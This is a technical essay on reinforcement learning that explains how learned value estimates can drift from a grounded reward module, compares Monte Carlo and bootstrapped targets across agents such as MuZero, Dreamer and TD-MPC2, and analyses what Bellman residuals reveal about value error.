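# Keeping Learned Values Tied to a Grounded Reward Module

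## How can learned values come apart from the reward they are meant to predict?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical signal, the reward. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position on a game board or the joint angles of a robot. It takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Whoever sets up the task defines it by choosing the reward, such as one point for a win or one point for every metre that a robot walks.

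The next reward alone is a poor guide to action. Most chess moves earn nothing by themselves, and their worth shows only many moves later. So the agent aims for a high *return*, the sum of all rewards from some step to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on if it follows a particular policy. Value depends on the policy, so a chess position is worth more to a strong player than to a weak one.

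Since a return is one reward plus the discounted return from the next step, values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

Here s′ is the state that follows s, and E is the average over the policy's choices and the environment's responses. In a finite problem with γ below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies this equation in every state. The rewards, the policy and the workings of the environment therefore completely determine the true values, so only estimates can be inconsistent with the reward.

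Many agents estimate rewards and values in separate parts of a neural network. The *reward module* (also called the reward head or reward model) outputs the immediate reward of a state or step. Its training is *grounded*, meaning that its targets come from outside the agent, as rewards given by the environment or assigned by people. The *value head*, or critic, outputs an estimate V̂ of the value. Good targets for the value head are harder to get, because a complete return is available only after the episode ends, and returns may vary a lot. Targets that use complete returns are called *Monte Carlo targets*. The common alternative is *bootstrapping*, which uses the value head's own estimate for the part of the return not yet received. The shortest such target is r + γV̂(s′). An *n-step target* uses n received rewards and the estimate for the rest of the return.

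Bootstrapping lets an agent learn from every step, but it also spreads errors. Suppose V̂ is too high by 1 in some state. At γ = 0.9, the one-step target for the preceding state is then too high by 0.9. Once the value head has fitted that target, the target for the state before that is too high by 0.81, even though no reward along the chain has changed. The error goes away only when the agent returns to the state where the error began and trains on the rewards it finds there.

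### How a planner scores a plan

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind agent that uses both a reward module and a value head to choose its moves. MuZero consists of three learned functions. The representation function turns recent observations into an internal state. The dynamics function takes an internal state and a candidate action, and outputs an immediate reward and the next internal state. The prediction function takes an internal state and outputs a suggested policy and a value. The reward module is the dynamics function's reward output, and the value head is the prediction function's value output.

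Before each move MuZero searches through imagined futures, with 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari video games. Each simulation follows a sequence of actions through the model until it reaches an internal state that is new to the search. If that took k steps, the score of the path is

score = r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r̂ₖ + γᵏV̂(sₖ)

where each r̂ is an output of the reward module and V̂(sₖ) is the value head's output for the last state. The search averages these scores for each action, tries high-scoring actions more often, and picks its move according to how often it tried each one. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, built the agent EfficientZero on top of MuZero; it keeps this score but predicts the discounted sum of the k rewards as a single number, the value prefix.

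Everything after step k enters only through the last term. For example, an agent might choose between two options with k = 1 and γ = 0.9. Option A gives a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards. Option B gives 0 now and leads to a state whose true value is 0.5, but the value head outputs 1.5 for it.

| | Predicted reward | True later value | Value head's output | True score | Planner's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
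| Option A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.35 |

The planner picks B, which is worth less than half as much as A. The reward module is right about both options, so someone who read only its outputs would expect the agent to take A. A smaller value error would have the same effect, since anything above 0.61 puts B ahead.

Searching deeper gives only limited protection against value errors. After k steps, an error in the value estimate still counts with weight γᵏ, and designers set the discount γ close to 1 because distant rewards would otherwise hardly matter. At γ = 0.99, five steps of search leave 95% of the error in the score, and halving it takes 69 steps. MuZero's discount on Atari is 0.997, at which halving takes 231 steps. Search can, however, replace estimates with predicted rewards. If the 0.5 that follows option B falls within the k steps, the reward module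 supplies that number in place of the value head's estimate. The value head still estimates any rewards beyond the point where the search stops.

Go, chess and shogi give no reward until the game ends, so Schrittwieser and colleagues omit the reward loss for these games. The search relies on the value head alone to estimate the outcome, even at positions where the game is already over.

Value errors in working agents can be much larger than the one in the table. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured these errors in TD-MPC2, an agent that controls simulated robots and plans with the same kind of score. They let the agent's policy network act for 100 episodes and compared the average return with the value head's estimate. The estimate was 15% too high for a hopping robot that had to stand, 231% too high for a trotting dog, and 746% and 2,159% too high on two humanoid tasks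 with 61 action dimensions.

One explanation is that the planner gathers the data, while the value head estimates what the policy network would earn if it acted alone. When the value head overrates an action that only the policy network would take, the planner seldom tries it, so no low reward arrives to correct the estimate. Consider a small graph with two terminal states. An agent that looks one step ahead and starts on the left always reaches the terminal state with a reward of 10, so it never corrects its overestimate of the other. When it later starts on the right, that overestimate leads it to the worse terminal state. An agent without lookahead would have reached the overrated state early and corrected the error. By steering the agent away from overrated actions, planning partly protects behaviour from value errors but can also leave those errors uncorrected.

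*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a similar problem in TD-MPC2, where the last term of the planner's score estimates the value of a weaker policy than the one the planner carries out. Learned values can also be too low, as TD-MPC2's were in the comparison in *Dream-MPC* (2026). The error was far larger when the agent had trained without its planner. An agent that underestimates values in this way passes over options that the reward module would score highly.

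### Which reward the value head learns from

It would be natural to assume that the value head learns from the reward module, so that getting the module right would sooner or later get the values right. In MuZero this is not how training works. The agent stores its games together with the rewards u that the environment paid out. Training takes a stretch of a stored game, runs the model for five steps along the actions that the agent really took, and penalises three kinds of error at each step:

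loss = Σ [ ℓʳ(u, r̂) + ℓᵛ(z, V̂) + ℓᵖ(π, p̂) ]

(A further term keeps the network's weights small.) The reward loss ℓʳ compares the predicted reward with the logged one. The policy loss ℓᵖ compares the suggested policy p̂ with the policy π that the search produced. The value loss ℓᵛ compares the value head's output with the target

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

where ν is the value that the search computed n steps later. On Atari n is 10. In board games the target is simply the final result, which makes it a Monte Carlo target.

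The rewards in the value target z are the logged rewards, u, not the reward module's outputs, r̂. According to Google DeepMind (2020), the value function predicts the sum of observed rewards, and the reward estimate predicts the last observed reward. Both heads therefore learn from the logged rewards, and neither trains the other directly. If an engineer edits the reward module and then resumes training on the old log, training moves the module back towards the old reward, and the logged part of every value target stays the same.

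The reward module still influences the learned values in two indirect ways. The first is through the search value ν, which the search computes from predicted rewards and the value head's own outputs. With γ = 0.997 and n = 10, ν has a weight of 0.97 in the value target. But in MuZero Reanalyze, the variant that Schrittwieser and colleagues designed for smaller amounts of data, the output of a recent copy of the value head replaces ν, so the value target no longer uses predicted rewards. The second is through the internal state. All parts of the network train jointly, so the reward loss shapes the features from which the value head computes its output. These shared features make it easier for the reward and value heads to agree, but the loss doesn't penalise them for disagreeing.

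A shared source does not guarantee correct values either. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) showed that the family of losses that includes MuZero's does not, in its usual form, always recover the correct model and value function. They also proposed corrections.

Other agents do learn their values from the reward module. In the Dreamer family, a learned model of the world generates imagined trajectories, the reward module labels each step, and the value head trains on the result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual target, the λ-return:

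Rₜ = r̂ₜ + γ[ (1 − λ)V̂(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁ ]

The parameter λ sets how much the target relies on predicted rewards and how much on value estimates. At λ = 0, the target bootstraps from a value estimate after one step. At λ = 1, it sums predicted rewards over the whole imagined trajectory and uses a value estimate only at the end.

The clearest case is Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded play alone, as described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They first fit the reward module to the rewards in the recordings. They then froze the main network and updated only the value head and the policy, using imagined trajectories with predicted rewards. Logged rewards therefore reach the value head only through the reward module. Editing the module before this last phase would change the reward in every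 value target that uses an edited prediction. The targets still rely on bootstrapping, because each imagined trajectory ends in a value estimate.

In this design, any errors in the reward module and the world model carry over into the values. Ye and colleagues warn of model exploitation, in which the policy learns to seek out imagined situations that look good only because of the model's errors. A designer might reduce this dependence by also training the values on recorded rewards, as the previous Dreamer does. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) train DreamerV3's value head mainly on imagined trajectories, with a loss weight of 1, but add a loss on stored experience and its logged rewards, with a weight of 0.3, to improve the values in environments where rewards are hard to predict. In such environments, a designer has to choose whether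 the values should match the reward module or the rewards the environment actually gives.

### Three meanings of "consistency"

Papers on these agents often describe their aim as consistency, and they use the word for three different relations.

Values are consistent with rewards when they satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The Bellman residual is the difference between the two sides.

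Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) study consistency between model and value in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*. They also start from the Bellman equation, but they apply it to imagined trajectories, where every reward and next state is a prediction. Some of their losses can adjust both the model and the values to fit each other. An agent could satisfy the equation by predicting zero reward and zero value everywhere, so Farquhar and colleagues also keep the grounded losses on real experience.

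EfficientZero, unlike MuZero, has a latent consistency loss, which pulls the internal state that the model predicted for the next step towards the one that the network computes from the next observation. This loss involves neither rewards nor values, so it can be zero while the value head is completely inconsistent with the reward module, although a better model of what happens next may well lead to better values.

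### What control by the reward module would mean

A separate reward module is appealing because an engineer can feed it situations, see which ones it rewards, and correct its mistakes. This helps only if the agent's behaviour follows the module. In the two-option example, the engineer would find the reward module accurate, but the agent would still take the wrong option because the value head determined its choice. The value head is much harder to check, since its output sums up a whole future and does not show which expected rewards it includes. Some work on AI alignment, including *What Values May an AI Learn?*, goes further and treats the critic as the part that determines an agent's goals.

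"Control" can be described with three tests. The *accuracy test* checks whether values equal the expected return in the situations where the agent trains. Lin and colleagues ran a test of this sort on TD-MPC2 by letting the policy act many times, averaging the returns, and comparing that average with the learned values. If the reward module is accurate, adding up its outputs gives the same return as adding up the environment's rewards.

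In the *reward edit test*, someone changes the reward in one place. Values should then change there and, by the discounted amount, in every state that leads there, and behaviour should change wherever the new values favour a different action. In the option B example, if the value head is now correct and the later value of 0.5 is a single reward, raising that reward to 1.2 lifts B's true score from 0.45 to 1.08, so the agent should switch from A to B. A MuZero-style planner that looks one step ahead would not switch if the engineer edited only the reward module, because the edited reward lies beyond the search and the value head still outputs 0.5. This agent fails the reward edit test even though it passes the accuracy test before the edit.

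The *new-situations test* checks whether values still match reward in states unlike those in training. The reward module and the value head are different functions with different targets, and training corrects their outputs only in states the data covers. They can both fit every training state and still extrapolate differently. In an unfamiliar state, the value head might output a high number even though the rewards the module would assign from there on add up to very little.

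## What does training on complete returns fix, and how much data does it take?

The most direct way to stop a value head from spreading its own errors is to train it only on Monte Carlo targets.

### From one reward to a complete return

The Monte Carlo loss compares the value head's output for each visited state with the return G that followed the visit:

loss = Σ ( V̂(s) − G )²

The loss is smallest when V̂(s) equals the average return after s. G doesn't include any output of the value head, so an error in one state can't spread through the targets to the states before it. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out, the drawback is having to wait for the episode to end, which one-step targets avoid.

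The n-step target lies in between:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV̂(sₜ₊ₙ)

Here the agent's own estimate has weight γⁿ, or no weight at all if the episode ends within n steps. The λ-return is a weighted average of the n-step targets for every n:

Gₜ^λ = (1 − λ) [ Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λGₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Gₜ⁽³⁾ + … ]

This is the recursive formula from the Dreamer agents written out in full. In a long episode, the weights of all the value estimates in it add up to γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ). At γ = 0.99 the weights are:

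| Target | Weight on the agent's own estimates |
| --- | --- |
| One-step (λ = 0) | 0.99 |
| n = 10 | 0.90 |
| n = 100 | 0.37 |
| n = 500 | 0.007 |
| λ = 0.9 | 0.91 |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.83 |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Complete return (λ = 1) | 0 |

A ten-step target still relies mostly on bootstrapping, because about 90% of the weight stays on the value head's own output. To cut that weight to a few per cent, the target has to include several hundred rewards.

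### Which policy the return describes

A complete return is one sample of a state's value, so on average it equals the true value, whatever the value head outputs. For this to hold exactly in a finite dataset, we should count only the first visit to a state in each episode, as *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) does. With enough episodes and a flexible enough network, the value head should pass the accuracy test in the states the episodes cover.

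Complete returns also reflect reward changes quickly. If an engineer edits the reward module and uses it to relabel the stored episodes, every Monte Carlo target that includes an edited reward changes at once by the correct discounted amount. With one-step targets, the change spreads back through the value head's estimates one state at a time.

All this holds only for the policy that produced the episodes. Suppose the agent in a stored episode opened the right door, then wandered about until time ran out and earned no reward. The Monte Carlo target for opening the door is 0. A better policy would walk straight from the door to a reward of 10, but a value head that learns from the old episode will underrate opening the door. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) describes the same problem for n-step targets, which include the rewards of the logged actions up to step n even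 if the agent would now act differently.

One-step targets largely avoid this. Many agents that learn from old data have a critic, Q̂(s, a), that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. Its one-step target combines the logged reward for a with an estimate of what the current policy would earn afterwards, so the old policy's later mistakes don't affect the target. With off-policy data, bootstrapping therefore not only saves time but also lets the agent value behaviour that it has never carried out from start to finish.

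An agent can instead collect a new batch of episodes every time its policy changes, which is common when training language models, or run a new search from old positions, as MuZero Reanalyze does. Complete returns from new episodes are valid for the current policy, but each batch may have to be large.

### Why long returns need many episodes

The return adds up the randomness of every step. If each of 1,000 steps contributes independent noise with variance 1, and there is no discounting, a single return typically differs from the expected return by about 32. To estimate the value of one starting state to within about 0.1, the agent would need to average 100,000 episodes, or 100 million steps. A lower discount factor would reduce the noise, but it would also reduce the weight of distant rewards.

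Bootstrapping can need far less data, because it pools experience from trajectories that pass through the same state. Cheikhi and Russo illustrate this with a website that has 100 versions of a landing page, all leading to the same checkout page. Suppose that 1,000 visitors see each version, 10% of them click through to the checkout, and 5% of those who click buy something. The Monte Carlo estimate for one version is the fraction of its own visitors who bought. It is based on about five sales, so its typical error is about 45% of the true rate. Bootstrapping multiplies that version's click rate by the estimated value of the checkout page. The checkout estimate uses all 10,000 people who reached that page and about 500 sales, so the typical error of the bootstrapped estimate is only about 10%. Monte Carlo estimation would need about 18 times as many visitors to be as accurate.

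Cheikhi and Russo proved a general version of this result for a fixed policy and a finite number of states. Learning from bootstrapped targets is usually called temporal-difference (TD) learning. As the number of trajectories grows, the ratio of TD learning's mean squared error to that of Monte Carlo estimation approaches the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. For a state s, this coefficient is a weighted average, over later states, of the share of visits to each that came after a visit to s. Later states get more weight if trajectories from s often reach them and their outcomes vary a lot. In the website example, each version accounts for only 1% of checkout visits, and the coefficient is about 0.055, or one eighteenth. If trajectories reach the states after s only through s, the coefficient is 1 and bootstrapping has no advantage.

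The saving can be even larger for the difference between two values, which an agent needs when it chooses between actions. Cheikhi and Russo simulated a chain with five states per layer and a horizon of 120 steps. With 2,000 trajectories, bootstrapping gave a squared error about five times smaller than complete returns did for a single value, and up to 100 times smaller for the difference between two values. Once two trajectories reach the same state, bootstrapping uses the same estimate for both from there on, so any error in that estimate cancels. The error in the difference therefore depends on how long the trajectories take to meet, while with complete returns it grows with the length of the episode.

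Complete returns are also hard to learn from when rewards are rare, because most episodes contain none. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) gives theoretical evidence that bootstrapping can be effective in this case, but notes that there is still no comprehensive theory of when it beats Monte Carlo estimation.

Pooling assumes that the state contains everything that affects future outcomes. If visitors from one landing page are more likely to buy once they reach the checkout, a single value for the checkout page is wrong for all of them, and more data won't help. Adding the landing page to the state removes the bias, but it also splits the checkout into 100 states, so data can no longer be pooled across landing pages.

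Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, calculated how much damage this bias can do in a small control problem where a hidden disturbance affects the one quantity the agent observes. Although the value head could represent the true value function exactly, a learner with one-step targets settles on a policy that costs 35% more than the best one available to it, because the value head attributes the disturbance's lasting effect to the observed quantity. Raising λ to 0.95 barely helps, but raising it to 0.99 removes almost all of the excess cost. The agent's own estimates still have about 80% of the weight at λ = 0.99 in this problem, so the change in weight alone can't explain the improvement. The improvement probably comes from the target covering about 80 steps of observed costs on average, up from 19 at λ = 0.95, while the disturbance lasts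 for about 20. Experiments with neural networks followed the same pattern, and giving the network its last 32 observations made no difference.

*TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018) found that deep networks trained on finite-horizon Monte Carlo targets did no worse than those trained with bootstrapping, even when rewards were sparse or delayed. Bootstrapping still did better than Monte Carlo targets with an infinite horizon. The paper varied the sparsity and delay of rewards to retest the long-held view that bootstrapping is the better method, which it traced to decades-old results with tables and linear functions. A finite-horizon target stops after a fixed number of steps and ignores what comes later. It contains only rewards and is less noisy than a full return, but it gives an agent no reason to work towards anything beyond the horizon.

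### Why bootstrapping can cost more over long horizons

Cheikhi and Russo's theorem assumes a table of values that fits the Bellman equation exactly on the data. A neural network leaves a small error at every step, and over a long horizon these errors can outweigh the benefit of pooling data.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with a task called the combination lock. The agent has to pass through up to 4,096 states in order. In each state, one of two actions moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start, and every step gives a reward of -1 until it reaches the end. They trained one network with one-step targets and another with 64-step targets, each on whichever of two datasets suited its method better. The two networks fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step network's values were much further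 from the true ones, and the errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. The data suited long targets well because the logged actions were optimal.

More data didn't solve the problem either. Park and colleagues recorded up to a billion steps for each of four difficult simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount, and trained four standard methods on them. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the hardest, which involves moving eight cubes. Enlarging one method's networks to 591 million parameters helped on some tasks but wasn't enough. Switching that method to n-step targets, with the same network size and objective, helped it make better use of extra data on many tasks and often improved its final performance. Values were only part of the difficulty, though, because methods struggled to score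 above zero on the eight-cube task without a policy that first picks a subgoal and then works towards it.

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, put the trade-off into a formula. For a task of H steps and n-step targets, the typical value error at the start satisfies

error² ≈ (H/n) · L + (1 − 1/n)² · H² · Ā²

L is the average squared residual, where a residual is the gap that remains after training between the critic's output and its n-step target. The residuals along a trajectory add up to the error at its start, and longer targets mean there are fewer residuals to add. Ā is the average advantage of the logged actions that the targets include. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of following the current policy, so it is negative when the action is worse than what the agent would do now.

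When H = 1,000, L = 0.01 and Ā = −0.001, one-step targets have no bias from old actions, and their error is √10, or about 3.2. With n = 10 and the same residual, the accumulated residuals contribute 1.0 and the old actions contribute a bias of 0.9. The total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 1.3. The next table adds longer targets and somewhat worse data.

| n | Accumulated residuals | Bias at Ā = −0.001 | Total error | Bias at Ā = −0.005 | Total error |
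| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 4.50 | 4.61 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 4.95 | 4.96 |

An average loss of 0.001 per action adds up to 1 over 1,000 steps. If the logged actions lose five times as much, every multi-step target in the table does worse than the one-step target. If the current policy produced the data, the average advantage is zero, so the bias disappears and the longest target is the best in this formula.

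The formula leaves out variance, the main drawback of long returns in Cheikhi and Russo's analysis. Xu and colleagues derived it for a deterministic chain, where long returns are no noisier than short ones. In a random environment, lengthening the targets would also require more episodes to offset the extra variance. The formula also relies on residuals having random signs, so that they partly cancel. If every residual in the example were +0.1, the one-step error would be 100 instead of 3.2. A discount factor limits how much error builds up. At γ = 0.995 and with random residuals, the one-step error would level off at about 1.0, however long the task.

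Xu and colleagues then ran their own version of the combination lock, in which they replaced some of the logged actions with wrong ones. On clean data, the one-step error grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states. The formula correctly predicts growth, but only by a factor of 2.8, and even residuals that all had the same sign would give only a factor of 8. One possible reason for the gap is that a million training updates were too few for one-step targets to pass value information along the whole chain back to the start. The 64-step targets avoided this growth on clean data but failed badly once the data contained any wrong actions.

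### Using long returns without the old mistakes

Since the best target length depends on how good the logged actions are, Xu and colleagues choose it step by step. Their method, HQL, draws a few actions (four in the main experiments) from a model of the behaviour in the data, and continues the target through the logged action only if the critic scores that action at least as high as all of them. In the notation used here, with Q̂ and V̂ taken from a slowly updated copy of the critic, the target is

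Yₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) + γcₜ₊₁ [ Yₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ]

where c is 1 if the logged action passes the comparison and 0 if it doesn't. When c is 0 the target is an ordinary one-step target. When c is 1 the target also includes the difference between what the rest of the logged trajectory suggests and what the critic currently estimates.

On the corrupted combination lock, HQL had lower errors than both one-step and 64-step targets at every length. It averaged 74% success on six groups of simulated robot tasks, compared with 49% for eight-step targets, the best of the simpler alternatives. Targets that used the same 16-step windows without the comparison did worst. On eight longer tasks of 1,000 to 5,000 steps, a variant of HQL that treats 25 actions as one decision reached 82%, compared with 53% for 100-step targets and 46% for 200-step targets. The results on these longer tasks come from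 a single training run per method.

HQL ties values to rewards less closely than these results might suggest. In the robot experiments, 77% of its targets were plain one-step targets, and none went beyond six steps. The critic's own scores also determine which logged rewards enter its targets. If the critic wrongly scores a good logged action below the alternatives, HQL cuts the target off at that point and leaves out the later rewards that could have corrected the error.

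Another option is an action-chunk critic, which takes a sequence of h actions as input and estimates the return from carrying out all of them. Its target can include h logged rewards without bias because it scores the same actions that earned them. The factor by which errors build up falls from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γʰ), or from 100 to about 20 at γ = 0.99 and h = 5. But the critic's estimates don't account for the agent's ability to react during the sequence, so they are too low in states where reacting matters.

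*Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (Song, Park and Lee, 2026) therefore trains an ordinary one-step critic and adds a loss, with weight β, that pulls it towards an action-chunk critic. In the paper's theoretical bound at γ = 0.99, the error from noisy one-step updates is at most 50 times the noise variance. Setting β = 0.01 lowers that factor to 25 but adds a quarter of the chunk critic's squared error, plus an interaction term, to the bound. The added loss is worthwhile only if the chunk critic is fairly accurate.

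The experiments are consistent with this account. On tasks where a robot arm moves objects, the method succeeded 76% of the time on average, compared with 38% for the one-step method it builds on, 35% for an n-step version of that method and 57% for a method that uses only action chunks. On navigation tasks, where a simulated body has to keep adjusting its movements, it succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 49% for the one-step method. Song and colleagues believe that action chunks work badly for this kind of movement, so the chunk critic was unreliable and made the one-step critic worse. The method also requires more computation because it trains a second critic and a second set of policies.

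### Observed returns as bounds

A return from an old episode is a poor target for an improved policy, but it can still serve as a lower bound. If some sequence of actions earned 3 from a certain state, and the environment isn't random, the best policy can earn at least 3 from there. A training method can therefore raise an estimate of 2 and leave an estimate of 5 alone. Using the same return as a target would pull the estimate of 5 down to 3.

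*Cal-QL* (2023) applies such a bound to agents that first train on recorded data and then continue in the real environment. It builds on CQL, which keeps values low during the recorded phase so that the agent doesn't overrate actions it has never seen. The values can end up much too small, and the agent has to correct them once it starts acting. *Cal-QL* stops values from falling below a reference value, which it estimates from Monte Carlo returns. In one set of tasks, a neural network trained to predict those returns worked about as well as the returns themselves.

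A lower bound corrects only estimates that are too low. If an engineer lowers the reward for some unwanted behaviour and relabels the data, the bound drops, but it doesn't push the old, higher estimate down. The rest of the training loss has to do that.

Abraham and colleagues use bounds in both directions in their method, LQL. For a logged stretch of m steps with discounted rewards G, the lower-bound penalty is

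max( 0, G + γᵐQ̂(sₜ₊ₘ, a*) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) )²

where a* is the action that the current policy would take at the end of the stretch. The upper-bound penalty works on later states. Suppose γ = 0.9, the critic outputs 10 for a state, and the agent reached that state in two steps without any reward. The best policy could then earn at least 8.1 from the starting point. If the critic outputs only 5 for the best action there, the two estimates conflict, and the penalty pushes the later one down. LQL adds both penalties to the usual one-step loss. Unlike the Monte Carlo returns in *Cal-QL*, these bounds still contain the critic's own estimates, so they enforce agreement between distant states more than they tie each state directly to rewards.

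The effect can still be large, as Abraham and colleagues found when they tested LQL on a task in which a simulated humanoid has to cross a giant maze. The reward is never positive, so no true value can be above zero. With one-step targets, the average value estimate rose above zero in 14 of 15 training runs and grew to more than 900 in magnitude, and the agent never solved the maze. Agents trained with four-step targets succeeded in 38.4% of attempts, and those trained with 64-step targets in only 6.1%. LQL with 64-step stretches kept its values in the possible range and succeeded 75.7% of the time. In the main comparisons, which used shorter stretches, the penalties slowed each training update by only 4.7% on average, because they reuse outputs that the one-step loss already needs.

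Xu and colleagues gave every method the same number of targets per update, and LQL averaged 62% and HQL 74%. But HQL reached only 28% on the giant humanoid maze. Abraham and colleagues report a far higher score there for LQL, with longer stretches of trajectory and a different training set-up, so the ranking may well depend on how much of each trajectory a method is trained on.

These bounds are less reliable when outcomes are random. If a state leads to a return of 10 or 0 with equal probability, its value is 5, but a lower bound from an episode that returned 10 will push the estimate towards 10. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this bias and test its effect by adding random noise to the agent's actions. LQL matched or beat one-step targets at every noise level they tried.

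## Does a small Bellman error show that values match the reward?

Checking a value against complete returns takes whole episodes, often a great many of them. The Bellman residual, also called the Bellman error, looks only one step ahead:

δ(s) = V̂(s) − ( r(s) + γE[V̂(s′)] )

Here r(s) is the average reward for the step out of s. Designers use the residual as a loss, training the value head to minimize the average of δ². They also use it to judge a value head after training or to choose between several.

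If the Bellman error is zero in every state the policy can reach, the values there are exactly right, because only the true values satisfy the Bellman equation. A trained network usually has some error left, though, and engineers can measure it only in states for which they have data.

### The reward that values imply

Any value function, however badly trained, is exactly right for some reward. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives that reward:

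R(s) = V̂(s) − γE[V̂(s′)]

If the environment paid this *implied reward* in every state, V̂ would be the true value function. Subtracting the grounded reward from it gives the residual:

δ(s) = R(s) − r(s)

The Bellman residual in each state is the difference between the reward that the values imply and the reward that the designer chose. If the residual is 10 in some state, the values are those of an agent whose reward there is 10 higher than the designer's.

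Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, built a training method on this relation. They proved that for a fixed policy, every critic has exactly one implied reward and every reward has exactly one correct critic. This let them drop the reward network and train the critic directly, so that its implied reward fits people's choices between pairs of short behaviour clips. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses the same construction for an agent that always takes the best action, replacing V̂(s′) with the highest action value in the next state. *From r to Q* (2024) proves a similar one-to-one link for language models.

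Computing the implied reward requires a value head, a policy and some knowledge of which states follow which. In principle, an engineer could list the states where the implied reward differs most from the reward module's output to find out what the value head has learned to favour.

### A foreign goal and a constant offset

In a hypothetical corridor of 1,000 states, an agent walks through the states in order. No state gives any reward, so every true value is 0. But the value head outputs 10 for the last state, and training has made the earlier values consistent with that. At γ = 0.99, the state before the last has a value of 9.9, and the state 20 steps before the end has a value of 8.2. If a side door at that point led to a real reward of 5, the agent would walk past it towards the last state, which gives no reward.

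The values are wrong along the whole corridor, but the residual is nonzero only in the last state, where it is 10. It is zero in the other 999 because each of their values is exactly 0.99 times the next state's value. The implied reward is also 10 in the last state and zero elsewhere.

Averaging makes the problem hard to see. The mean squared residual is 100/1,000, or 0.1, the same as if every state had a small random residual of about 0.3. If the data contain no step out of the last state, the loss is exactly zero even though the values are just as wrong, so training gets no gradient to correct them.

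Now suppose every value is too high by 100 in a task that never ends. The residual is 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1 in every state, so the loss is ten times larger than for the foreign goal. Yet the agent acts as it would with the true values, because the offset raises every action's score equally.

| Error in the values | Mean squared residual | Mean value error | Changes which action ranks first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
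| Foreign goal of 10 | 0.1 | 1 | Yes, at the side door |
| Foreign goal of 10, last state missing from the data | 0 | 1 | Yes, at the side door |
| Constant offset of 100 | 1 | 100 | No |

An offset can cause harm if some action ends the episode. The value after that action is zero by definition and doesn't include the offset, so an agent whose other values are all too high will put off ending the episode. Hejna and Sadigh ran into a related problem. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change people's predicted choices between clips of equal length, but it shifts the critic's values, which could then keep rising during training. They penalized large implied rewards to stop this.

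### How much a small residual guarantees

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, worked out how the residual relates to the value error, Δ(s) = V̂(s) − V(s). Subtracting the Bellman equation for the true values from the definition of the residual gives

Δ(s) = δ(s) + γE[Δ(s′)]

This is itself a Bellman equation, in which the residual takes the place of the reward and the value error takes the place of the value. The value error is therefore the expected discounted sum of the residuals that the policy will meet from s onwards:

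Δ(s) = E[ δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … ]

In the corridor, this sum contains a single residual of 10, twenty steps away, which discounting reduces to 8.2. Xu and colleagues' formula for errors over long horizons starts from the undiscounted sum.

Residuals can be positive or negative, so their effects can add up or cancel. If the mean absolute residual is C, the mean absolute value error lies between C/(1 + γ) and C/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a mean absolute residual of 1 means the mean absolute value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. It reaches the upper limit when all residuals have the same sign, as with the constant offset, and the lower limit when the value errors alternate in sign. For example, if two states lead to each other and one value is too high by 0.503 while the other is too low by 0.503, both residuals have an absolute value of about 1.

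The value head with the smaller Bellman error can therefore be the less accurate one. Fujimoto and colleagues compare a set of values that are each 1 too high with a set that are each randomly 1 too high or 1 too low. Both sets are equally far from the true values, but the mean Bellman error is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second.

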